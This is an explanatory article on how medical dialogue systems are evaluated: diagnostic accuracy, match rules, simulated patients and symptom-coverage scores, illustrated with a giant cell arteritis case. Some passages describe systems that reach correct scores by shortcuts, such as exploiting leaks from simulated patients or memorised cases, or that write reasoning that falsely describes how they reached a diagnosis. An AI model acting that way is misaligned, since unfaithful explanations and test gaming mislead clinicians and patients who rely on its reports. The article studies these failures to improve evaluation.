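# Whether a correct diagnosis shows that a medical dialogue system is reliable

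## How a system diagnoses by dialogue, and what "reliable" can mean

A medical dialogue system is a program that asks a patient questions and then gives a diagnosis. Early systems picked their questions from a fixed list of symptoms and chose among a handful of diseases. Newer ones run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can converse freely. Developers hope these systems will make medical advice cheaper and easier to reach. A standard measure of progress is diagnostic accuracy, the share of test cases in which the system's diagnosis matches the reference diagnosis (the one counted as correct).

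A correct diagnosis does not show how the system reached it. The system may not have asked about the symptoms that would justify the diagnosis, or it may have asked and then not used the answers. Whether such a system is reliable depends partly on what "reliable" means, and researchers use the word for quite different properties.

### From self-report to diagnosis

The patient speaks first. This opening statement, before any question, is the self-report. In one of the online consultations that Liu, Wei and colleagues (2018), in *Task-oriented Dialogue System for Automatic Diagnosis*, collected from a Chinese health website, a parent writes that a baby has phlegm in the throat and watery diarrhoea, and wants to know what medicine to give. The doctor asks about a cough (there is none) and about choking on milk (the baby sometimes vomits it). Self-reports tend to be thin. *DxFormer* (2022) puts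 the usual number of symptoms in them at one or two, and in the 710 cases that Liu and colleagues assembled, covering four childhood illnesses, the average ran from 1.70 to 2.87 depending on the illness. The doctors' questions then brought up roughly three more, some of which the patients denied. A symptom that the patient confirms only when asked is an elicited symptom. (Many papers speak of "explicit" and "implicit" symptoms instead, and count the denied ones among the implicit.)

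After each answer, the system either asks another question or stops and names a disease. Test designers usually cap the number of turns. In medicine, settling on a diagnosis before gathering enough evidence is called premature closure.

Liu and colleagues trained a system to make this choice by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with numerical rewards. A dialogue that ended in the right disease earned 44 points and a failed one lost 22, with one point deducted for every turn. None of those points depended on which symptoms the system asked about. A lucky early guess therefore scored slightly higher than a careful enquiry with the same result. The trained system found the right disease in 65% of simulated dialogues, after about five turns on average. The questions did help, since a simple classifier was right in 59% of cases when it saw only the self-report and in 71% when it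 saw every recorded symptom.

Systems built on language models can choose their questions more deliberately. *Ask Patients with Patience* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called APP that keeps a running probability for each candidate disease. At every turn, APP drafts up to five questions, generates plausible replies to each, and estimates how those replies would shift the probabilities. It then asks the question estimated to leave the least uncertainty.

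Testing these systems on real people is expensive and hard to repeat, so researchers mostly use a simulated patient, a program that answers the system's questions from a stored case. *Knowledge Grounded Conversational Symptom Detection with Graph Memory Networks* (2021) gives a typical case, in which the disease is bronchiolitis and the patient initially reports a runny nose and a cough. If the system asks, the simulated patient will confirm a sore throat and harsh breathing, and will deny vomiting and fever. The case has no information about a rash.

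In a dialogue, a patient can thus report a symptom, deny it, or not mention it. A denial is evidence against some diseases, and often useful, but an unmentioned symptom is not evidence either way, since the patient may well have it. A fourth possibility is that the system asks about a symptom and the stored case has no answer. Liu and colleagues' simulated patient then replies "not sure", and their system records that reply under a different code from a symptom that never came up.

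Other simulated patients answer no when asked about any symptom the case does not mention. *MDDial* (Macherla, Luo and colleagues, 2023) used one to test systems on its English-language dataset of diagnostic dialogues. A denial in those transcripts may therefore reflect only a gap in the stored case. This could penalise a good system that asks about a telling symptom the case omits, because the false denial gives it reason to doubt the correct diagnosis.

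More recent designs control the patient's answers more carefully. The simulated patient in *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) says it does not know the answer if its profile lacks the information. Three annotators checked all 265 of its answers in 45 dialogues and found that 0.75% contradicted the profile. For *MTDiag*, a large dataset for testing diagnostic conversation, Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues (2026) generated the patient's sentences in advance, so a language model only selects which ones to use during a dialogue. They also mark symptoms the patient denies separately from those that are not known, to catch systems that assume a symptom is absent because the patient has not mentioned it. Zhu and colleagues instead instructed their simulated patient to work in details of daily life that suit its personality. This makes the conversation more natural but gives the tester less control over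 the history, meaning the whole record of what the patient volunteered, what the system asked and what the patient answered.

### One headache, three dialogues

Chouayfati and colleagues illustrate what can go wrong using the example of a patient who begins, "I've had this headache for about three weeks." The case comes from a published case report, and the reference diagnosis is giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries, usually in the head and neck, that mostly affects people over 50. Without treatment, the visual problems it causes can lead to permanent blindness, according to nidirect's *Giant cell arteritis (temporal arteritis)*, a public information page from Northern Ireland.

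In dialogue A, the system asks about scalp tenderness, jaw pain when chewing and changes in vision. The patient confirms all of them, and the system diagnoses giant cell arteritis. In dialogue B, the system asks about stress, screen time, hydration and family history, all of which fit a migraine or a tension headache, and diagnoses a tension-type headache. The patient goes home without urgent treatment and may lose their sight. Both dialogues are illustrations; Chouayfati and colleagues did not test any model on the case.

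A third dialogue, C, constructed for comparison and not part of MTDiag, isolates the problem. The system asks B's questions about stress, screen time, hydration and family history, and the patient gives unremarkable answers. The system then diagnoses giant cell arteritis.

Accuracy counts A and C as correct and B as wrong. But in C, the patient said nothing that points to the disease except that the headache was persistent. A system might have reached that diagnosis because it gives the same one for every persistent headache, or because its training data included the published case report, a possibility that Chouayfati and colleagues acknowledge for this part of their dataset.

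Philosophers of medical information have made much the same distinction for human beings. In *Diagnosis, misdiagnosis, lucky guess, hearsay, and more*, Hogan and Ceusters (2016) imagine a Mr Jones who has type 2 diabetes. A doctor concludes this from a history, an examination and laboratory tests. A friend who claims to be a seer concludes it from Mr Jones's horoscope and the position of the moon. Both are right, but Hogan and Ceusters count only the doctor's conclusion as a diagnosis because of how the doctor reached it. The system in Dialogue C had a better basis than the seer, since it knew about the headache, but the patient's answers contributed about as little to its conclusion.

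Dialogue A, for its part, falls well short of proof. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Symptoms, Physical Signs, and Laboratory Tests* (2020), van der Geest, Sandovici and colleagues pooled 68 studies of 14,037 patients whom doctors already suspected of having giant cell arteritis. Of these patients, 30.5% had it. For each symptom they calculated a positive likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the symptom is among patients with the disease than among those without it:

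| Symptom | Positive likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| Jaw pain on chewing | 4.90 |
| Scalp tenderness | 1.85 |
| Headache | 1.33 |
| Visual disturbance | 1.20 |

Multiplying the odds of the disease by the ratio gives the new odds. A 30.5% chance is odds of about 0.44, and jaw pain raises them to about 2.15, or a 68% chance. If the three symptoms were independent, scalp tenderness and visual disturbance would raise the chance to roughly 83%, but that assumption probably overstates their combined weight. A person who comes in with a headache would also start from a much lower chance than patients whom a doctor already suspects of having the disease. Van der Geest and colleagues conclude that no single feature can rule the disease in or out, and that patients need imaging of the arteries, a biopsy or both. The answers in dialogue A therefore justify putting giant cell arteritis at the top of the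 list and testing for it urgently.

### Five claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who says that a system "got it right" in a case like this may mean any of the following:

- The diagnosis is correct, in that it matches the reference diagnosis.
- The system asked relevant questions.
- The answers support the diagnosis: the history contains enough evidence to justify it.
- The system used the answers: its diagnosis depends on them, and would change in the right direction if they changed.
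- The system's stated reasoning, the explanation it writes for its diagnosis, describes what it actually did.

In dialogue C the system gives the correct diagnosis, but its questions are irrelevant and the patient's answers do not support the diagnosis. In a variant of dialogue A, the system could ask about scalp, jaw and vision, hear the patient deny all three symptoms, and still diagnose giant cell arteritis. If the patient does have the disease, the questions are relevant and the diagnosis is correct, but the answers count against that diagnosis. Such a patient is plausible, because in the pooled studies only 37.5% of people with the disease had jaw pain on chewing, 38.9% had a tender scalp and 33.9% had visual disturbance.

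Or suppose the patient confirms all three symptoms, but a biopsy and later scans point to some other cause. The questions were relevant, and the answers made giant cell arteritis the leading explanation on the evidence then available, but the diagnosis is wrong. Any competent diagnostician will also be wrong in this way now and then, since nearly 8% of patients who were suspected of having the disease but did not have it had jaw pain on chewing. A test that scores only the final answer would rank this dialogue below dialogue C.

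A tester cannot tell from a single transcript whether the system used the patient's answers. Suppose a system diagnoses giant cell arteritis for any headache lasting more than two weeks. In dialogue A, it would ask three good questions, receive three yeses and give a correct diagnosis that the answers support, but it would have given the same diagnosis after three noes. The tester would have to change the patient's answers and run the dialogue again to discover this.

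The opposite can happen in dialogue B. Suppose the patient mentions pressure at work and long hours in front of a screen, and the system diagnoses a tension-type headache because of these answers. Had the patient denied both, the system would have moved away from that diagnosis. The system did use the patient's answers, but it had asked the wrong questions and reached the wrong diagnosis.

The reasoning a system states may not be how it reached its diagnosis. The system with the two-week rule could still write that jaw pain and scalp tenderness suggest giant cell arteritis, which is medically sound but would be a false account of what produced the diagnosis. An accurate explanation doesn't make a diagnosis good either. For example, "the headache has lasted three weeks, so it is giant cell arteritis" might describe exactly what happened in dialogue C.

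### What "reliable" can mean

In engineering, a reliable machine is often one that does the same thing every time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes this idea from aviation, nuclear power and the car industry and applies it to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence. The paper calls it consistency. To calculate one measure of it, an evaluator runs each task several times, finds the share of successes *p*, and averages (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks. On the headache case, a system that names giant cell arteritis in all ten of ten runs scores 1. With eight correct runs it scores 0.36, and with five it scores 0. But a system that wrongly diagnoses a tension-type headache in all ten runs also scores 1, because *p* = 0 gives the same score as *p* = 1.

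Rabanser and colleagues also compare the steps an agent takes from run to run, which for a medical dialogue system would mainly be its questions. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) similarly requires both the same outcome and a similar path to it. By this stricter standard, a system that switched between dialogue A and dialogue C would be inconsistent, even if its diagnosis never changed.

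People also call a system reliable when it keeps giving right answers in new conditions, such as when a patient says that chewing "wears my jaw out" rather than describing jaw pain as in the test cases. Rabanser and colleagues treat this as robustness and measure it as accuracy under the changed conditions divided by accuracy under the original ones, capped at 1. A system that drops from 60% to 45% scores 0.75, but one that stays at 30% scores 1, so the ratio means little without the accuracy. They applied their measures to 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

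A system's diagnostic accuracy can also hold steady while its questioning gets worse, which a test of diagnoses alone would miss. Macherla and colleagues trained DialoGPT, a fairly small conversational language model, on dialogues they had built from sentence templates, then tested it on new templates by writers who had not seen the originals. Its accuracy was 48.8% on the new templates and 47.5% on the original ones, but its score for asking about symptoms relevant to the disease fell from 0.309 to 0.241 on the new templates.

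Macherla and colleagues use "reliable" more narrowly. In their view, a system that diagnoses correctly while asking about irrelevant symptoms is not reliable. They therefore give a dialogue credit in their reliability score only if the diagnosis is correct and symptom coverage, the match between the system's questions and the relevant symptoms, reaches a set threshold. A system that produced dialogue C on every run and under every rewording of the complaint would be perfectly consistent and robust on this case, but its reliability score would be zero.

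Zhu and colleagues' evaluation of APP uses "reliability" in a different sense. Human experts rated from 1 to 5 how well the predicted disease agreed with verified medical knowledge, giving a 1 to any prediction that contradicted medical guidelines. In the same questionnaire, they separately rated how well the system gathered information from the patient. A system can therefore get a high reliability score even if it asks poor questions, and the score doesn't show what the system would answer on a second run.

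## What diagnostic accuracy measures, and how it can be high without the evidence

Diagnostic accuracy depends on which answers the tester accepts as matching the reference diagnosis, and that choice can change the score by tens of percentage points. A system can also score well without getting much information from its patients, and some tests make this easy.

### What counts as a match

Let *d* be the system's diagnosis in a case and *r* the reference diagnosis, and let *m*(*d*, *r*) equal 1 if the two match and 0 if they do not. Then, summing over all *N* cases,

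accuracy = Σ *m*(*d*, *r*) / *N*

Under exact match, the strictest rule, *m* is 1 only if the two names are identical. This suits a system that picks from a fixed list, such as the one Liu and colleagues trained on four childhood illnesses. A system that writes freely might answer "temporal arteritis" when the reference diagnosis is "giant cell arteritis", and exact match would mark the answer wrong even though both names refer to the same disease. In *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025) therefore had a language model judge whether two names were equivalent. The model's judgments agreed with those of medical experts 93.35% of the time.

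Testers can also compare disease codes. ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification, assigns M31.6 to giant cell arteritis and G44.2 to tension-type headache, and Chouayfati and colleagues set a match between ICD-10 codes as the minimum target for a diagnosis. The codes form a hierarchy, in which the first three characters stand for a category and the later ones narrow it down. Suppose a system sees four patients whose reference diagnosis is M31.6 and gives four different answers:

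| System's diagnosis | Code | Full code matches | Category matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giant cell arteritis | M31.6 | yes | yes |
| Giant cell arteritis with polymyalgia rheumatica | M31.5 | no | yes |
| Thrombotic microangiopathy | M31.1 | no | yes |
| Tension-type headache | G44.2 | no | no |

The system's accuracy is 25% if the full code has to match and 75% if the category is enough. Neither figure is quite fair. Requiring the full code counts the second patient's diagnosis as wrong, although the patient would get much the same urgent treatment. Polymyalgia rheumatica, which causes pain and stiffness around the shoulders and hips, often accompanies giant cell arteritis. Accepting the category counts thrombotic microangiopathy, in which clots block the smallest blood vessels, as correct even though it is a different emergency.

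Scoring against the full diagnostic code can also be stricter than medicine requires. Chouayfati and colleagues illustrate the American version of ICD-10 with a broken wrist, coded S52.501A, which specifies the right arm and a first visit for a closed fracture. The international code stops at S52.5. A system that recognises the fracture but mistakes a first visit for a follow-up would be marked wrong under the American code and right under the international one.

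Doctors usually consider several diagnoses at once, and many systems return a ranked list. Top-*k* accuracy is the share of cases in which at least one of the first *k* diagnoses on the list matches the reference:

top-*k* accuracy = (cases with a match among the first *k* diagnoses) / *N*

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested AMIE, an experimental system from Google, on patients at a Boston clinic. Its first diagnosis matched the reference diagnosis in 55 of 98 cases (56%), one of its first three did in 73 (75%), and one of its first seven did in 88 (90%). All three figures describe the same conversations. The matching rule was lenient, since the raters accepted a diagnosis that was very close to the reference but not exact.

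Some patients have more than one disease. If *D* is the set of diagnoses the system gives, *R* the reference set and |*D* ∩ *R*| the number of diagnoses in both, then

precision = |*D* ∩ *R*| / |*D*|

recall = |*D* ∩ *R*| / |*R*|

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Say a patient has both giant cell arteritis and polymyalgia rheumatica, and the system lists giant cell arteritis, migraine and tension-type headache. Precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.4. A rule that requires the two lists to contain exactly the same diagnoses would score this answer 0, while a rule that requires only one shared diagnosis would score it 1.

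The any-match rule can count a conversation as correct even when it includes many wrong suggestions. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) examined conversations between members of the public and three language models. At least one relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model, but only 34% of all the conditions the models mentioned were correct.

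### Right answers without the evidence

Whatever the matching rule, a system can score well by favouring common diseases. For example, of 100 patients with a headache, 80 might have a tension-type headache, 18 a migraine and 2 giant cell arteritis. A system that asks nothing and always diagnoses a tension-type headache has an accuracy of 80%. Another system questions every patient and correctly diagnoses 62 of the 80, 14 of the 18 and both patients with giant cell arteritis, so its accuracy is lower, at 78%.

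Averaging the recall for each disease reverses the ranking. The guesser scores 100%, 0% and 0%, for an average of 33%, while the questioner averages 85%. But this average gives a disease with two patients as much weight as one with eighty. If the questioner missed one of the two cases of giant cell arteritis, its average would fall by about 17 points.

Always guessing the most common disease succeeds less often when the diseases are about equally common. Of the 710 cases that Liu and colleagues assembled, 200 were infantile diarrhoea, 200 bronchitis, 160 upper respiratory infection and 150 functional dyspepsia (indigestion with no visible cause). A program that answered "infantile diarrhoea" to every parent would be right in 28% of them. That is still higher than the success rates of the two dialogue programs that Liu and colleagues compared with their trained system. One chose its actions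 at random and succeeded in 6% of dialogues. The other followed handwritten rules and succeeded in 23%, after 17 turns on average. Beating either program by a wide margin is therefore weak evidence that a system's questions are useful.

A short list of candidates helps even more. Johri and colleagues' test, CRAFT-MD, uses 2,000 case descriptions, 1,800 of them from practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. The system receives either the full description, a dialogue with a simulated patient, or only that patient's first message. It then picks from four diagnoses or, in a second version, names one without any options. These are the results for GPT-4, by now an old model:

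| What GPT-4 received | Accuracy with four options | Accuracy without options |
|---|---|---|
| Full case description | 82.0% | 48.6% |
| Dialogue | 62.7% | 26.4% |
| Dialogue, rewritten as a summary | 66.9% | 27.2% |
| Patient's first message only | 52.0% | 13.3% |

GPT-4 scored 52% when given four options and only the opening message, slightly better than it did with the entire case and no options. Lucky guesses explain part of this. If GPT-4 had picked at random whenever it could not name the disease unaided, its score from the opening message would have risen from 13.3% to only about 35%. The options probably also narrow the search, since a rash that could be dozens of things may fit only one of the four. Scores also fell without options partly because, as medical experts found, some of the public cases then allowed several diagnoses. However, dermatologists who worked through the skin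 cases scored 86% with options and 87% without.

The self-report can also give the answer away. The classifier accuracies that Liu and colleagues reported, 59% from the self-report and 71% from all recorded symptoms, conceal large differences between the illnesses:

| Illness | Self-report alone | All recorded symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Infantile diarrhoea | 89% | 91% |
| Bronchitis | 71% | 93% |
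| Upper respiratory infection | 44% | 52% |
| Functional dyspepsia | 28% | 34% |

A parent who writes that a baby has watery diarrhoea has almost named the illness, so further questions can add very little to diagnostic accuracy. For bronchitis, they add 22 points. A system that questions people badly would therefore look like a good diagnostician on a test set with many such diarrhoea cases, but not on one with many bronchitis cases.

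Simulated patients can leak information too. A real patient might say that chewing makes their jaw ache, whereas a language model given the case notes might answer "jaw claudication", a technical term that strongly suggests giant cell arteritis. In CRAFT-MD, the simulated patient used technical language in 7.22% of the conversations that experts reviewed, though all of the case descriptions contained it. Sometimes the notes name the disease. When Chouayfati and colleagues prepared hospital records for their dataset, they removed the diagnostic conclusions from the radiology reports in one portion and dropped cases whose history named the illness.

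Simulated patients may leak information more subtly if they answer "not sure" about anything missing from the record, as Liu and colleagues' does. In their data, a symptom is marked yes or no only if it came up in the original consultation. A "no" from the simulated patient therefore also reveals that the real doctor and the parent discussed the symptom, often because the doctor thought it worth asking about. "Not sure" reveals that they didn't discuss it. Over many training dialogues, a system could learn to use this difference to infer what the doctor suspected, though it is unknown whether Liu and colleagues' system did.

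Finally, the test case may have been in the system's training data, since exam questions and published case reports are widely available online. Johri and colleagues looked for signs that GPT-4 had memorised their cases and found none, but their method can miss memorised text, and nobody knows how often. They also wrote 100 new skin cases and kept them private.

The models also did worse in dialogue than with full case descriptions on the private cases, so memory cannot be the whole explanation for the drop in accuracy. It could explain part of the drop on cases in the training data, because a full description repeats the wording used in training and a dialogue breaks it up.

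### What the questions add

If a system can score 59% from the self-report, an accuracy of 65% after a dialogue is a gain of six points. That gain is the most that the questions can claim credit for. It helps to set it against what a complete record would have allowed:

share of the possible gain = (*A*(dialogue) − *A*(self-report)) / (*A*(full case) − *A*(self-report))

Here *A* is accuracy under each condition. For Liu and colleagues' system, the share is (65 − 59) / (71 − 59), or one half.

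Liu and colleagues presented their dataset in 2018 as the first annotated dataset for a medical dialogue system. They had people mark every symptom in real online consultations, found 144 different ones, and kept the 67 that occurred at least ten times. They trained the system on 568 cases and tested it on 142, so the six-point gain amounts to only eight or nine cases. The two accuracy figures also come from different kinds of program. The self-report figure comes from a support vector machine (a standard classifier), while a neural network held the dialogues. The change of program could account for some of the gain, or it could have hidden some of the benefit of the dialogue.

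Johri and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the same model the first message alone and then the whole dialogue. From the figures in the table above, GPT-4 achieved 36% of the possible gain with four options and 37% without. GPT-3.5, an older model, achieved 14% with options. Mistral-v2-7b, a small open model, was right less often after asking its questions (42.6% of cases) than after the first message alone (44.8%). Even a good system might not reach 100% on this measure, because a case description may contain examination findings that a patient could not easily report, such as whether a blister breaks under firm pressure.

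To test whether GPT-4 had gathered the evidence but lost track of it over many turns, Johri and colleagues rewrote each dialogue as a single paragraph. This raised its accuracy with four options from 62.7% to 66.9%, closing about a fifth of the gap with its accuracy when given the full case. Most of the remaining gap was presumably due to information that never came out in the conversation. Dermatologists who reviewed a sample of the skin-disease dialogues judged that GPT-4 had gathered a complete relevant history in 71% of them, and that only 53% ended with enough information to settle on a single most likely diagnosis.

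More recent models differ in whether dialogue improves their accuracy. *KlinikeBench* (2026) compares dialogue with an intake summary that covers the main complaint, its severity and duration, and the patient's medical history, medications, allergies and family history. This summary contains much more information than a self-report, so it is a harder baseline. Across 333 tasks, GPT-5.4 was 12.9 percentage points more accurate in dialogue than with the summary. DeepSeek-v4-pro's accuracy fell from 63.9% with the summary to 29.4% in dialogue, and DeepSeek-v4-flash's fell from 64.2% to 18.0%. The two DeepSeek models must have either failed to obtain information that an intake form would have collected or mishandled it.

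However, a gain in accuracy over the self-report is an average, so it could come from a third of the dialogues while the system ignored the patient's answers in the others. Finding out which dialogues produced the gain would require a test that removes symptoms from individual histories.

### Who supplies the evidence

With a complete case description, somebody else has already decided what was worth asking. A simulated patient leaves that to the system, and recent tests mostly find that accuracy then falls sharply. *Hx2Dx* (2026), which counts partially correct diagnoses as well as correct ones, and *MedRoundsQA* (2026), which allows up to 20 turns, give the following figures:

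| Test | Model | Full case | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hx2Dx* | GPT Luna 6 | 83.9% | 47.4% |
| *Hx2Dx* | Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.7% | 38.5% |
| *MedRoundsQA* | GPT-4o | 67.5% | 31.6% |
| *MedRoundsQA* | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.8% | 26.7% |
| *MedRoundsQA* | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.5% | 24.7% |

Every model in *Hx2Dx* was less accurate in conversation than when given the full case. GPT Luna 6 was the most accurate with the full case but came third in conversation, behind GLM 5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so a hospital that chose a system by its score on written cases might not get the one that diagnoses best in conversation. *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* applies the CRAFT-MD approach to questions from neurosurgery board exams and also finds lower accuracy in conversation.

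In *MedRoundsQA*, Kimi-K2.5 was the most accurate model in dialogue. It was right in 42% of cases, although its questions covered only 14% of the items of information that the test tracks. HuatuoGPT, a medical model, covered the most items, 37%, but was right in 36% of cases. We can't tell from these percentages whether Kimi-K2.5 asked fewer but better questions or was better at guessing from little information.

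The evidence on this point is mixed, in part because some simulated patients now volunteer information. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 357 of the 579 publicly sourced patients in *TeleMedBench* proactive, so a system may receive symptoms it never asked about. They found that models that questioned patients more extensively tended to make better clinical decisions, but also made more misleading or potentially harmful statements. No model did well overall. The best configuration passed 23.4% of cases, although a pass required good communication and correct use of software tools as well as sound decisions.

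Human actors are a more demanding substitute for patients, and the results with them look much better. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann et al., 2025) compared an earlier version of AMIE with 20 primary care physicians. Trained actors played each of 159 scenarios twice by text chat, once with AMIE and once with a physician, without knowing which was which. AMIE and the physician then each submitted a ranked list of three to ten diagnoses, and three specialists judged whether any of them matched the correct diagnosis or came very close. AMIE had the higher top-*k* accuracy for every *k* from 1 to 10. The physicians listed only about five diagnoses on average, which puts them at a disadvantage when *k* is large, but they were also less accurate at *k* = 1, where list length makes no difference.

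To find out where this advantage came from, Tu and colleagues had AMIE diagnose from transcripts of the physicians' consultations. It did about as well as it had from its own conversations, and better than the physicians who had asked the questions. In this study, AMIE's lead therefore came from how it interpreted the answers, and its questioning was roughly as good as the physicians'. The first ten turns usually held enough information for an accurate list of diagnoses, so AMIE's accuracy depended little on the later part of the dialogue. The physicians may have been at a disadvantage because they were not used to consulting by text chat.

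In a later study, *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026), physicians could speak to their patients, who were played by actors, over video. Clinical evaluators rated AMIE's diagnoses across 100 scenarios as at least as good as the physicians'. But actors follow scripts, and the scripts usually include a disease. Much of primary care consists of ruling disease out, yet only about a dozen of Tu and colleagues' 159 scenarios had no new disease to find, so a system that diagnoses disease too readily would lose few points.

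With real clinic patients, AMIE's first diagnosis was right in 56% of cases. This figure cannot be compared directly with the results from actors, because Brodeur and colleagues tested a different version of AMIE on different illnesses. Their reference diagnosis was also less certain than one written into an actor's script. Three physicians who had not seen AMIE's output worked it out from each patient's records eight weeks after the visit, but in 52 of the 98 cases no test had confirmed it, and it rested on a clinician's judgement. Most of those clinicians had received AMIE's transcript and list of possible diagnoses before they saw the patient. If the list influenced what they wrote in the records, it may have helped produce some of AMIE's matches. AMIE scored somewhat higher in the cases without a confirming test, which is consistent with such an influence, but those cases may simply have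 been easier.

The clinic patients used a system designed to interview them. Bean and colleagues studied people who used a general-purpose chatbot and had to decide for themselves what to tell it. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each of them one or two of ten newly written scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, to treat as their own. The participants had to name the relevant conditions and decide what kind of care to seek. One group used GPT-4o, another Llama 3 and a third Command R+. A fourth group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines and health websites.

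When the researchers gave the models the scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversation with participants, the models named one in 66% to 73% of cases. The final answers of participants who used a chatbot included a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the group without a chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming one.

Accuracy fell twice, for different reasons. The first fall came partly from missing evidence. The opening message left out important information in 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. The second fall happened because people often did not take up the chatbot's correct suggestions. A medical dialogue system that gives its own diagnosis to a doctor would avoid the second problem but not the first. The three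 models date from 2024, and newer ones may question people better. Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether higher scores on medical tests will lead to better results with real users.

They also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o in place of the participants. These simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the people had. For each of the three models, the simulated users' scores across the ten scenarios were unrelated to the human scores, so a scenario that was hard for people was not necessarily hard for the simulated users.

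## Scoring whether the system asked about the relevant symptoms

A symptom coverage score depends on how the tester decides which symptoms are relevant. Some testers use the individual patient's record, some use a list of symptoms that accompany the disease, and others use a list of questions that clinicians consider essential. The same conversation can score well by one of these standards and badly by another.

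### Symptoms in the patient's record

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Knowledge-Routed Relational Dialogue System for Automatic Diagnosis*, went by the patient's record. They collected 527 consultations from a Chinese health website, covering five illnesses such as pneumonia and hand, foot and mouth disease, and had four annotators with a medical background mark the symptoms. Each stored case lists the symptoms in the self-report and those that came up afterwards, with a yes or no for each. A question counts as a match if it concerns a symptom that came up afterwards:

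matching rate = (questions that match) / (all questions)

In one of the paper's examples, a parent reports that a baby vomited during the night. One system asks about diarrhoea, a runny nose, and then sputum twice. The parent answers "maybe not" to diarrhoea and "not sure" to the rest, because the record has no information about those symptoms. Another system asks about fever, which is also missing from the record, and then about loss of appetite and bloating, both of which the parent confirms. Both systems diagnose dyspepsia, but their matching rates are 1/4 and 2/3. The question about diarrhoea counts as a match because the record contains an answer to it, even though that answer is no.

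Xu and colleagues compared three systems on 104 test cases. The first is a basic agent that copies the design in *Task-oriented Dialogue System for Automatic Diagnosis* (2018). The second, Sequicity, is a general-purpose dialogue system. The third is their own system, KR-DS, which adds statistics on which symptoms go with which diseases.

| System | Diagnostic accuracy | Matching rate | Average turns |
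|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 73.1% | 11.0% | 3.92 |
| Sequicity | 28.5% | 24.6% | 3.40 |
| KR-DS | 74.0% | 26.7% | 3.36 |

The basic agent and KR-DS differed in accuracy by a single patient, yet KR-DS's questions matched the record more than twice as often. Sequicity's questions matched almost as often as KR-DS's, but it failed in over 70% of cases. On this evidence, neither accuracy nor the match rate predicts the other well.

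Three people with a medical background also played the patients in the 104 test cases. They talked to each system and rated it from 1 to 5 on the validity of its diagnosis, the relevance of its questions and its fluency. The basic agent received the lowest rating for relevance because it often asked about unrelated symptoms. The raters judged relevance from medical knowledge and the conversation so far, so their ratings are some evidence that the matching rate reflected a real fault.

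The matching rate is a form of precision, applied to symptoms instead of diagnoses. If *A* is the set of symptoms the system asks about and *R* is the set of relevant symptoms, precision is |*A* ∩ *R*| / |*A*| and recall is |*A* ∩ *R*| / |*R*|.

*DxFormer* uses recall, where *R* is the set of symptoms that came up after the self-report, whether the patient confirmed or denied them. Suppose the record of the vomiting baby contains only diarrhoea, loss of appetite and bloating. Recall is then 1/3 for the system that asked about sputum twice and 2/3 for the other system. Precision for the repetitive system is 1/3 rather than 1/4, because the set of symptoms it asked about contains sputum only once. Scoring by recall alone rewards asking about everything. A system that asked about all 41 symptoms in Xu and colleagues' dataset would have a recall of 100% on this case and a precision of 7%.

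Both measures treat the original consultation as the standard. If the doctor on the website never asked about a telling symptom, a system that does ask about it gets no credit. Online consultations are short, so the best system's rate of 27% may be due as much to sparse records as to poor questions.

### Symptoms of the disease

Macherla and colleagues raise this objection to the matching rate, and their disease-wise score instead gives credit for any symptom on a list for the disease. If *k* is the number of relevant symptoms the system asks about,

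*S* = (*C* / *N*pred) × *k*

*C* = min(*N*gold, *N*pred) / max(*N*gold, *N*pred)

Here *N*gold is the length of the original dialogue in the dataset, *N*pred is the length of the system's dialogue, and *C* is a penalty for being shorter or longer than the original.

In one of the dataset's dialogues, the patient reports chills and fever. The doctor asks about breast tenderness, body aches and fatigue, the patient confirms all three, and the doctor diagnoses mastitis, an inflammation of the breast. A system that reproduced this dialogue would have *k* = 3 and *C* = 1. Its score depends on *N*, which the paper describes only as the number of sentences. If *N* counts only the doctor's turns, *N* = 4 and the score is 3/4, or 0.75. If it also includes the patient's sentences, *N* = 8 and the score is 3/8, or 0.375.

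The doctor's turns are the more likely reading. The paper lists the shortest dialogues as one turn long, and even those must contain a patient's opening and a doctor's diagnosis, so a turn there seems to be one exchange. It also reports that the systems' dialogues average 6.13 "sentences" for one model and 7.64 for the other, which is close to the test dialogues' average of 5.9 turns. The calculations below assume this reading.

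The mastitis dialogue scores below 1 because the diagnosis takes up a turn but isn't a question. When a dialogue has *k* questions, all of them relevant, and is as long as the original, its score is *k*/(*k* + 1). Four questions give 0.8 and nine give 0.9, but the score never reaches 1. A tester who required at least 0.8 would fail every three-question dialogue, even if all three questions were relevant.

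The length penalty lowers the score further. These are the scores for other ways of handling the mastitis case, where the original has four doctor's turns:

| Relevant questions | Irrelevant questions | *N*pred | *C* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0 | 6 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 7 | 0 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

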